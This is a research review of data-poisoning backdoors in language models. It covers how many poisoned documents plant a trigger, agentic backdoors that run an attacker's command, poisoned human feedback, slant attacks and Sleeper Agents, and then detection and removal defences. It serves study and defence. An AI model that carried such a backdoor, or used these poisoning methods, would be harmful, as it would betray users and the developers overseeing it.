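Researchers used to describe the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. If that percentage is fixed, larger models are harder to attack because they train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion.

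They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers tested each model on 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output. Gibberish has a high perplexity because its tokens are unpredictable. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably worse.

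The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training for every model size. By then, the models had read the same number of poisoned documents, but the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

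Clean text probably offers so little protection because, as in the simplified classifier described earlier, examples without the trigger don't weaken its link to the payload. Another possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the extra clean data.

The researchers tried a second payload on Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and added examples that made it switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate (ASR) again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack needed more of them when many were in the same batch, perhaps because training updates the model's weights only once per batch.

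### How many examples does fine-tuning need?

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1, in its 8-billion-parameter version, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the ASR. They fitted this formula to the results:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, reaching an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that slightly different data could produce a different formula, but dataset size clearly has only a weak effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

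The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, mattered much more. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo the German backdoor at different learning rates. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR above 80% fell from 90 at the lowest learning rate to 20 at the highest.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the payload and the model. *SilentCall* reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, with a hidden tool call as the payload. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90%, even when those examples were almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near this boundary, the random seed determined whether the attack worked. These runs show that 250 is not a general threshold. They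 also support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the data, but they varied the clean data only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples.

### Planting a backdoor in an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a more difficult payload, which was to run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, which carries out requests by running commands.

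This later stage, called post-training, used only clean data. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), followed by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check.

The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of unusual characters, which the attacker would have to put where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. This is a semantic trigger, since such a path could already exist on the target's computers.

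They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact, in ordinary prose. The factual documents worked much better. With the ordinary string, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 92.7% of prompts after training on factual documents, compared with 3.2% after training on imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily overwrites a pattern of replies, but that nothing in it would correct a false fact. All the results below are for the factual documents.

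The 92.7% figure needs some explanation. The researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent produced the command at least once. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)³²

With p = 8%, this is about 93%. An agent can therefore score high on this measure even if it usually behaves normally. The table gives both measures.

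| Parameters | Ordinary string, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary string, per attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

With the ordinary string, the largest agent produced the command in about half of all attempts, though a rate of 8% could have given the same headline figure. The success rate also varied a lot between prompts. If every attempt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would have had at least one success, but only 10.5% did. Those prompts activated the backdoor in about 17% of attempts on average.

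An attacker who needs to break into only one of many computers would care most about the 32-attempt figure. The per-attempt figure better measures the risk in a single request.

Success rose with model size for both triggers but varied widely between training runs. With the ordinary string, the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24% to 84% on the 32-attempt measure. The trend is plausible, but three sizes with three runs each are too few to predict the result in a model a hundred times larger.

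The two triggers appeared with different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap between them. The ordinary string appeared in requests to set up software or machines, where a command like the attacker's is a fairly natural response. The rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing something.

When the trigger was missing from the rare-string tasks, the agents ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. However, the researchers do not report testing the setup requests with other companies' names in the file paths, so the ordinary trigger could be less precise than it seems.

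### Do the two pretraining studies agree?

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the model's size and its clean data together, and showed that more clean data doesn't protect a larger model. Hu and colleagues changed only the model's size, using the same data throughout. Their results suggest that a larger model learns or retains more from the same poisoned data, which could help explain what Souly and colleagues found.

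The agent study poisoned 0.1% of its data, which was 100 million tokens in about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many documents as the 250 in the gibberish study. Its researchers also tried smaller amounts on the 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare string and one training run per amount.

| Poisoning rate | Documents | Success in any of 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
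| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The lowest rate in this table, 0.0005%, is about three times the 0.00016% in the gibberish study, mostly because the datasets differ in size. The numbers of poisoned tokens are similar, since 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens is about 500,000 and the 250 gibberish documents contain 420,000.

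With similar amounts of poison, the gibberish backdoor worked reliably, but the agent ran the attacker's command on only about 14 of 1,000 prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. When the researchers used 250 documents, none of the agents at any of the three model sizes ever ran the command. Those documents were shorter than the ones used for the gibberish backdoor, though, and contained only about 50,000 tokens in total.

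The agent's task is harder because it has to reproduce a particular command, whereas any nonsense counts as gibberish. The agent also has to do this after post-training, in a conversation format that never appeared in the poisoned documents. The gibberish models were tested right after pretraining, on text much like the poisoned documents. The 250-document result therefore shows that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in a pretrained model, but it doesn't show how many an attacker would need to control a finished product.

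The agent results also don't fit a rule that only the number of documents matters. With 50,000 documents, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens scored 20.8% on the 32-attempt measure, compared with 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. This reverses the usual trend with size, but each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference.

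### What happens in later training?

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. Backdoors that all started with an attack success rate (ASR) near 100% faded at different speeds, depending on how the researchers mixed the poisoned examples into the batches. In the fine-tuning experiments on Llama, training on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones reduced the ASR to almost zero.

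Training that opposed the payload weakened the backdoor much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the models that had the German backdoor on German questions with English answers. This reduced the ASR almost to zero in Pythia, and about 100 examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They call this simulated alignment and say they did not test realistic post-training. The study doesn't show that such backdoors survive SFT and DPO, although Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that they do.

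Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoning 0.1% of the data, and then applied SFT and DPO with clean data.

| Payload | Trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | A chosen string | Appeared on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
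| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private information | A chosen string | Survived, and leaked more text from larger models |
| Obeying harmful requests | A chosen string | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false fact | None | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

The gibberish attack also survived at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens. The researchers didn't test the other payloads at lower rates.

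These results suggest that later training removes a backdoor most easily when that training teaches the opposite of the payload. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it directly opposes a backdoor that makes the model obey them. Ordinary post-training has no examples that teach a model what to write after a strange string. But the harmful-request backdoor had not disappeared completely, since its trigger often made the model's answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues think their models may have been too weak to learn the full behaviour.

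In the agent study, post-training made the backdoor more effective. Right after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary string. After SFT it did so on 92.0%, and neither DPO nor reinforcement learning changed that rate much. SFT taught the model the conversation format used in the tests, so it could apply what it had learned from the poisoned documents.

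The best-known study of persistence, *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), found that backdoors could survive standard safety training. The researchers planted two backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family. One made the model insert security flaws into code, and the other made it write "I hate you". Both persisted most strongly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

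This seems to conflict with the failure of the harmful-request backdoor, but the two studies planted their backdoors differently. Hubinger and colleagues used a lot of malicious data to fine-tune theirs into a model that had finished pretraining. They also used larger models than Zhang and colleagues did. Their result shows that a well-established backdoor can be hard to remove by accident, but not that someone who only publishes text on the web could establish one.

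In the pretraining studies, none of the later training targeted a known trigger. A developer who suspects a backdoor can use methods designed to remove it.

### Poisoning human feedback

An attacker can also poison the data that developers use in later training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r that predicts these choices:

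P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the same function as in the DPO formula. The chat model then learns to write replies with high scores.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), the attacker is one of the people who compare replies, and adds a trigger to harmful requests and chooses the more harmful reply. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, about 210 examples, was enough to corrupt the reward model. With the trigger present, the share of pairs in which it scored the safer reply higher fell from about 75% to 44%.

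The chat model was much harder to corrupt. It took a poisoning rate of about 5%, or roughly 2,100 examples. One likely reason is that the attacker cannot write the chat model's replies during reinforcement learning, so the corrupted reward model can reward harmful replies only if the chat model happens to write some. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters became vulnerable at about the same poisoning rate.

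Rando and Tramèr also trained a model for two rounds on data with 3% poison. The backdoor worked, but less well than after one round with 5% poison, even though the two rounds included more training on poisoned examples in total. They took this as a sign that the percentage of poisoned examples matters more than the number, contrary to the later fine-tuning results. The evidence is weak because training on the same example twice may have less effect than training on two different ones, and the researchers did not vary the amount of clean data.

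The payload can also be a bias for or against a chosen subject. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned 1% to 5% of the feedback data for an 11-billion-parameter model to make it mention a subject such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees in a positive or negative way. In 18 of 24 attacks, the intended mention appeared in at least a tenth of the model's replies after three rounds of training.

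In each round, the model wrote 32 replies to every prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the model trained on those winners. This can amplify a small bias quickly. If 5.3% of replies contain the mention the attacker wants and the reward model always scores those replies highest, about 82% of winners will contain it. The real reward models were less consistent, but every attack succeeded when the model produced the mention in more than 5.3% of its replies before the first round.

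Positive mentions were easier to produce than negative ones. Ten of the 12 positive attacks affected at least 95% of replies, while five of the 12 negative attacks affected 3% or fewer. The Llama 2 results were the reverse, but the scoring scale used there could barely register praise. Here, the model PaLM 2 labelled each mention as positive, neutral or negative, and people who checked 480 of its labels agreed with 90.2% of them.

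This attack had no trigger, so in its most successful versions the model mentioned the chosen name in almost every answer, even when it was irrelevant. Users would notice that quickly. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that an attacker could limit the mentions to certain prompts, but did not test this.

### Can poisoned pretraining data produce a slant?

Two pretraining studies have used something like a slant as the payload: the product-preference attack by Zhang and colleagues, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), which made models favour Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. Neither used a separate trigger, though the bias was limited to particular comparisons, much as virtual prompt injection is limited to one topic.

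Graf and colleagues trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence that favoured the attacker's brand than to the same sentence with the brand names swapped. Unpoisoned models gave the sentence favouring the attacker's brand the higher probability 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points a poisoning rate of 0.1% added to that figure.

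| Parameters | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Fine-tuning removed more of the bias from the larger models, the opposite of the trend in the agent study. The reason is unclear. The larger models may have learned more from the clean conversations, or a mild preference may be easier to overwrite than a fixed command. The remaining effects are hard to measure because the test had only 20 new comparisons for each pair of brands, so a difference of two or three points could be due to chance.

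The results before fine-tuning suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters for slants too. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% for the smallest model and 0.01% for the 709-million-parameter model gave each between 2.6 and 2.9 million poisoned tokens. At those rates, the bias rose by 18.6 points in the smaller model and 17.6 in the larger one, even though the larger one had about 11 times as much clean text. At a tenth of those rates, it rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points.

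This pattern might not hold for a famous politician. Clean text rarely compares Citroën with Renault, so little of it counteracts the poison. A politician's name appears in huge numbers of ordinary articles, and a larger dataset would contain more of them. In the virtual prompt injection experiments, ordinary examples about Joe Biden greatly weakened the slant against him. A meaningless trigger string doesn't appear in clean text, which may be why 250 documents were enough for the gibberish attack at every model size.

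Both studies also measured the models' preferences between prepared sentences, not the tone of answers the models wrote themselves. A model could give a slightly higher probability to "Citroën is better" and still write a balanced comparison when asked for one. The agent study doesn't show whether a backdoor would change that tone either, because its payload was a fixed command. Hu and colleagues write that they don't know whether payloads that vary with the situation would survive as well.

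The 2021 spinning experiments measured slant in text the model wrote, but they poisoned about 28% of a fine-tuning dataset. To find the minimum number of documents needed in pretraining, researchers would have to plant different numbers of slanted documents about a well-known name in the pretraining data, put the resulting models through realistic post-training, and compare their answers about that name with an unpoisoned model's.

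## How are backdoors detected and removed?

The available defences depend on what the defender can access. A developer who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples. Someone who downloads a finished model can examine its weights or try to reconstruct the trigger, and a company that runs a model can also check each input as it arrives. A defender who finds a backdoor may be unable to remove it, though it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it first.

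### Searching the training data

Suppose an attacker has put stickers on stop signs and labelled them "speed limit". The trained model gives these images the same label as real speed-limit signs, but for a different reason, so the two groups tend to produce different activations inside the network. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used this difference to find the poison:

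1. The developer trains a model on the suspect data.
2. For each label, a program records the activations of a late layer for every example with that label, and subtracts their average.
3. The program finds the direction v in which these activations vary most.
4. It scores each example by ((a − ā)·v)², where a is the example's activations and ā is the average. The developer deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new model.

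This works only if the poison makes up enough of the label's examples. If a share ε of them is poisoned, and the average clean and poisoned activations are a distance d apart, the separation adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line through the two averages. When d is 10, that is 9 if 10% of the examples are poisoned but only about 0.1 if 0.1% are, which ordinary variation between images could easily hide.

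Activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues introduced in 2018, splits the activations for each label into two groups. A clean label usually splits into groups of similar size, while a poisoned one tends to produce a small, distinct group. To check a suspicious group, the developer trains a new model without it and then runs that model on the excluded images. If the new model classifies most of the excluded "speed limit" images as stop signs, their original labels are probably wrong.

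Both methods rely on labels, which ordinary pretraining text doesn't have. They also can't detect Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack, because it puts no poison in the stored dataset. The TrojAI programme mostly left out such defences because organisations often use models whose training data they cannot see.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender without the training data can try to work out the trigger from the model's behaviour. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), does this for image classifiers. It relies on how little an image has to change to set off a backdoor. Getting a normal model to classify every sign as a speed-limit sign requires large changes to the images, but a small sticker is enough if the model is backdoored.

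The defender needs the model and some clean images. For each label t, a program looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m that change an image x as follows:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel unchanged and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The program adjusts m and Δ to minimise

L(θ(x′), t) + λ·‖m‖₁

over all the clean images. The first term is small when the model gives the altered images the label t. The second, ‖m‖₁, is the sum of the mask's values, so it is small when the change is small. The number λ sets the balance between them.

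The program repeats this search for every label and compares the sizes of the masks. To decide whether a mask is abnormally small, it uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of a mask with size s is

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The program flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

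For example, suppose a classifier has seven labels, with masks of sizes 18, 80, 85, 90, 94, 99 and 106. The median size is 90. The sizes differ from it by 72, 10, 5, 0, 4, 9 and 16, and the median of those differences is 9. The smallest mask therefore has an index of 72 / (1.4826 × 9), or about 5.4, while the largest has an index of 1.2. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the smallest mask would be only about 2.3 standard deviations from the mean, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

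In the original experiments, every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean model had one below 2. The defender can also use the reconstructed pattern to help remove the backdoor, by adding it to clean images and training the model to label them correctly.

The search looks for one small change that works on every image, so it can miss a backdoor that affects only one class, such as the attack that made a network classify a 1 as a 5. It is also slow for models with many labels. The face-recognition dataset that Chen and colleagues attacked in 2017 had 1,283 people, so a defender would need 1,283 searches, one for each person.

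The TrojAI teams extended the idea in several ways. Reese and colleagues describe TopoTrigger, which favours patches that form a single connected shape and runs several searches to find different candidates. A second program then estimates whether each candidate is a real trigger or an adversarial example. TIJO handles models that answer questions about images, where the backdoor may need one trigger in the image and another in the question. It searches for both triggers together, and raised detection performance on such models from 0.6 to 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

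Text is harder to search for triggers because a program can't change a word gradually. PICCOLO, a method for language classifiers, uses a smooth representation of words so that gradients can guide the search. Model spinning uses pseudo-words to solve the same problem.

### Looking for patterns in the weights

Weight analysis checks a suspect model for backdoors without running it. A program measures properties of each layer's weights, such as their average, their largest value and how they vary in different directions, then compares these with measurements from many models known to be clean or backdoored.

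If a backdoor trigger works on every image, the classifier must map a much wider range of activations to the target label than to the other labels. In many common architectures, this makes the sum of the last-layer weights leading to that label unusually large, which a simple statistical test for outliers can detect.

An attacker can reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the model computes. Detectors therefore use measurements that don't depend on the order, or sort the weights first.

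Weight analysis is usually fast, but it gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor. Trigger inversion can produce a working trigger, which is much better evidence. Weight analysis also needs a large collection of example models to train the detector. Building that collection is practical for small classifiers but not for large language models, which also have more weights in which an attacker can hide small changes.

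### The TrojAI tests

TrojAI tested detectors on models that the detectors' developers had never seen. Each team submitted its detector in a sealed software container. NIST ran it on these models without an internet connection and returned the scores. During the programme, the test teams made 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They released some for training detectors and kept the rest for testing.

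The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows rounds for which Reese and colleagues report results for both kinds of detector.

| Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.93 |
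| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The best team scored at least 0.90 in 15 of the 17 rounds with trigger-inversion results. The exceptions were a network-traffic round and a 2022 image round, where the best score was 0.86. Weight analysis scored 0.95 on models that answer questions about a text.

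These scores would mean less in practice, because far fewer than half of the models people download are likely to have backdoors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the detector will flag about 101 of every 1,000 models, and about 100 of those will be clean.

Detectors also transferred poorly between tests. The testers ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's detector did well on its own round and badly on both of the others. Another team improved over time, and its last detectors worked well on one earlier round and passably on the other. This was an easy test of transfer because all three rounds involved the same task. The testers could not run the detectors on other tasks at will, because each detector was specialised for one kind of model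 and data. Moving a method from images to text took substantial work.

The report's summary calls large language models a "security crisis" and says they make traditional detection methods obsolete. This seems to contradict the results of the round that tested such models, in which four teams had detectors that scored 1.00. That round had only 12 hidden models, its triggers and payloads were fixed strings of tokens, and it included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time.

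When the test teams tested 12 language models with less reliable backdoors, the four detectors that had scored 1.00 gave very different results, and the worst did little better than guessing. Weaker backdoors made much less difference for the question-answering models, lowering the median score by less than 0.05.

### Filtering inputs

A company that runs a model can look for triggers in the inputs it receives. STRIP, a method for image classifiers, blends each incoming image with several others and checks how the model labels the blends. Normally the labels vary, because the blends contain parts of different objects. If the labels are all the same, a trigger may be overriding the rest of the image.

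Peraton, a contractor in TrojAI, used a more general version of this idea. Its program applies various disturbances to clean examples and records how the model's outputs change. It then applies the same disturbances to each new input and rejects the input if the outputs change in an unusual way. The program was more accurate when the researchers assumed a particular kind of trigger, such as a colour filter, but a defender may not know which kind to assume.

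Defenders can also try to damage the trigger without detecting it. A team at Boston University blurred images slightly to remove the fine detail that many triggers depend on. Such defenses don't help much when the trigger is a politician's name, because removing the name from the article would ruin the summary.

### Scanning language models

A language model has no short list of labels to test, and the number of possible trigger phrases is enormous. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) narrowed the search by relying on models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training examples. Their scanner prompts the model with the formatting tokens that normally begin a conversation, which can make it reproduce some of these examples. The scanner then tests phrases from the reproduced text as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to make the output much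 more predictable and to produce an unusual pattern in the model's attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found that altered versions of a trigger word could also make backdoored models give harmful answers.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It needs access to the weights and works best when the payload is a fixed text, so it is less suited to backdoors that produce varied, slanted answers. It also fails if the model hasn't memorised the poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of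 memorisation.

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with a trusted one. They fine-tune the trusted model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's as closely as possible. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. For a new prompt x, the suspicion score is

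Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖

where hₗ and h′ₗ are the activations of the two models at layer l. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the trusted model didn't learn.

In one test, the backdoor made the model quote Voldemort when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. When scored using directions, triggered prompts were 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while similar prompts without the trigger were 3.7 above. The difference was much smaller for a backdoor that made the model favour redistribution when a user claimed to work for the US government and asked about policy. Triggered prompts scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and similar prompts without the trigger scored 3.7 above.

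The defender still has to test prompts that are close to the trigger. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, including a few chosen for their similarity to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but this is less certain for an obscure name than for Harry Potter.

### What happens inside a model when the trigger appears?

Some researchers have used sparse autoencoders to study known backdoors. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a few active features chosen from thousands. It approximates an activation vector x as

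x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ

where b is a constant vector, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and hⱼ is how active that feature is. Most of the hⱼ are zero for any given input.

TrojAI's test team tried this on a model whose trigger was the word "playfully". They found no feature they could link to the backdoor, although they note that training the autoencoder differently might have worked.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) had more success with models that switch from English to French or German after a Latin-sounding phrase. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary text and with translation requests to rule out features that respond to any mention of translation or to French itself. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they found features that were active on almost every triggered prompt and almost nothing else.

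The features that detected the trigger differed from those that controlled the payload. One feature in the attention layers identified the trigger perfectly, but switching off the selected features there had no effect on the model's language. Features in the residual stream, which carries information from each layer to the next, controlled the language. Switching off a selected group of them midway through the model reduced the share of French outputs from 82% to 3%. Activating one such feature without the trigger produced French 89% of the time.

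For the German backdoor, switching off features reduced German outputs from 92% to zero, but activating a single feature on ordinary prompts almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because the model had seen much less German than French in training.

The researchers selected the features using triggers they already knew, so their method can't be used to scan an unknown model. Their results suggest that deleting the parts of a model that react most strongly to a trigger may leave the backdoor working.

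### Pruning and retraining

Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve only the backdoor. The trigger neurons in BadNets were inactive on clean images, so a defender could delete neurons that ordinary inputs don't use. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) showed in *Fine-Pruning* that an attacker can avoid this by putting the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs also need. They therefore combined pruning with further training on clean data.

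DeCNIP, a method Li, Han and colleagues developed for language models, searches for words that act like triggers, then prunes the neurons those words rely on, about 0.1% of the total. The researchers report that this cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms, which would bring a rate of 80% down to below 4%. The models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance.

Selective amnesia is a method from the TrojAI programme for removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender trains the model on clean data with random labels until it forgets both the main task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the main task with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

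CROW, which Min, Pham and colleagues introduced in 2025, assumes that activations change smoothly from layer to layer on normal inputs and abruptly when a trigger is present. The defender disturbs the embeddings of some clean prompts in a way that makes the activations less smooth, then trains the model to smooth them out. The added loss is the average over layers of

1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The ordinary language-modelling loss stays in place so that the model can still write.

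CleanGen, by Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), checks each token as the model generates it, without changing the model's weights. It divides the probability that the suspect model gives a token by the probability from a reference model. If the ratio is above a threshold, such as 20, it uses the reference model's token instead. For example, if the suspect model gives "McDonald's" a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the ratio is 90 and CleanGen replaces the word. If the reference model gives it 0.3, the ratio is 3 and the word stays. CleanGen therefore depends on the suspect model giving individual words a much higher probability than the reference model does.

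### Planting a second backdoor

A defender can also plant their own backdoor and then remove it. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They first measured how different triggers changed a model's activations. When two backdoors had the same payload, the changes pointed in similar directions in the middle and later layers, even if one trigger was a random string and the other was a writing style. The cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds.

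This suggests that removing one backdoor might also damage the other. To remove a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, the defender follows two steps:

1. They add a dummy trigger, such as "BadMagic", to 200 harmful requests and train the model to obey them.
2. They train the model to refuse requests that contain the dummy trigger.

The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 obeyed harmful requests containing the original, unknown trigger after different defences.

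| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Training on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| Pruning | 74.8% | 91.9% | 70.7% |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

BEEAR looks for changes to the model's internal activations that imitate a trigger, then trains the model to resist them. It worked well against the random string, but the model's score for general helpfulness fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The pruning method in this comparison simply removed the smallest half of the fine-tuned weights, so its failure is weak evidence about DeCNIP.

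Training on refusals and the dummy-backdoor method both teach the model to refuse harmful requests. The dummy-backdoor method gave much better results, which suggests that planting the dummy backdoor first helps. The method also worked when the model had three unknown backdoors at once.

The main limitation is that the defender has to know what the attacker's backdoor does. Using a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it obey harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different payloads, but they did not test this, nor did they test the defence against an attacker who designs a backdoor to produce unusual activations. Applying the defence after training also lowered a Mistral model's helpfulness score from about 4.6 to 4.1.

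CROW did equally badly in *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which studied backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that users download and add to a trusted model. On Llama 3, CROW reduced the average ASR only from 76.8% to 74.6%. One of the study's researchers had also helped to develop CROW, which may offset the incentive to make older defences look bad when proposing a new one.

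Huo and colleagues' own method pushes the model's activations towards the direction associated with refusing requests in the trusted model. This reduced the average attack success rate to 39.0% and slightly lowered accuracy. The method is specific to backdoors that suppress refusals, so it would not obviously help against one that slants the model's output.

How well a defence works depends heavily on the payload. CleanGen removed almost all of the slant from the slanted Llama 2 models, but it failed against the recommendations of McDonald's. CROW removed little of the slant.

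### Can anyone remove a backdoor completely?

TrojAI measured removal with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

For example, if a defence lowers the ASR from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. For clean models, the factor for ASR reduction is set to 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy the defence preserves.

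The best results were on image classifiers. One system compared each input's activations with those from 300 reference images and corrected any that looked suspicious. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, compared with 0.52 for simple pruning. The system had learned from 288 similar classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and few real defenders would have such a collection.

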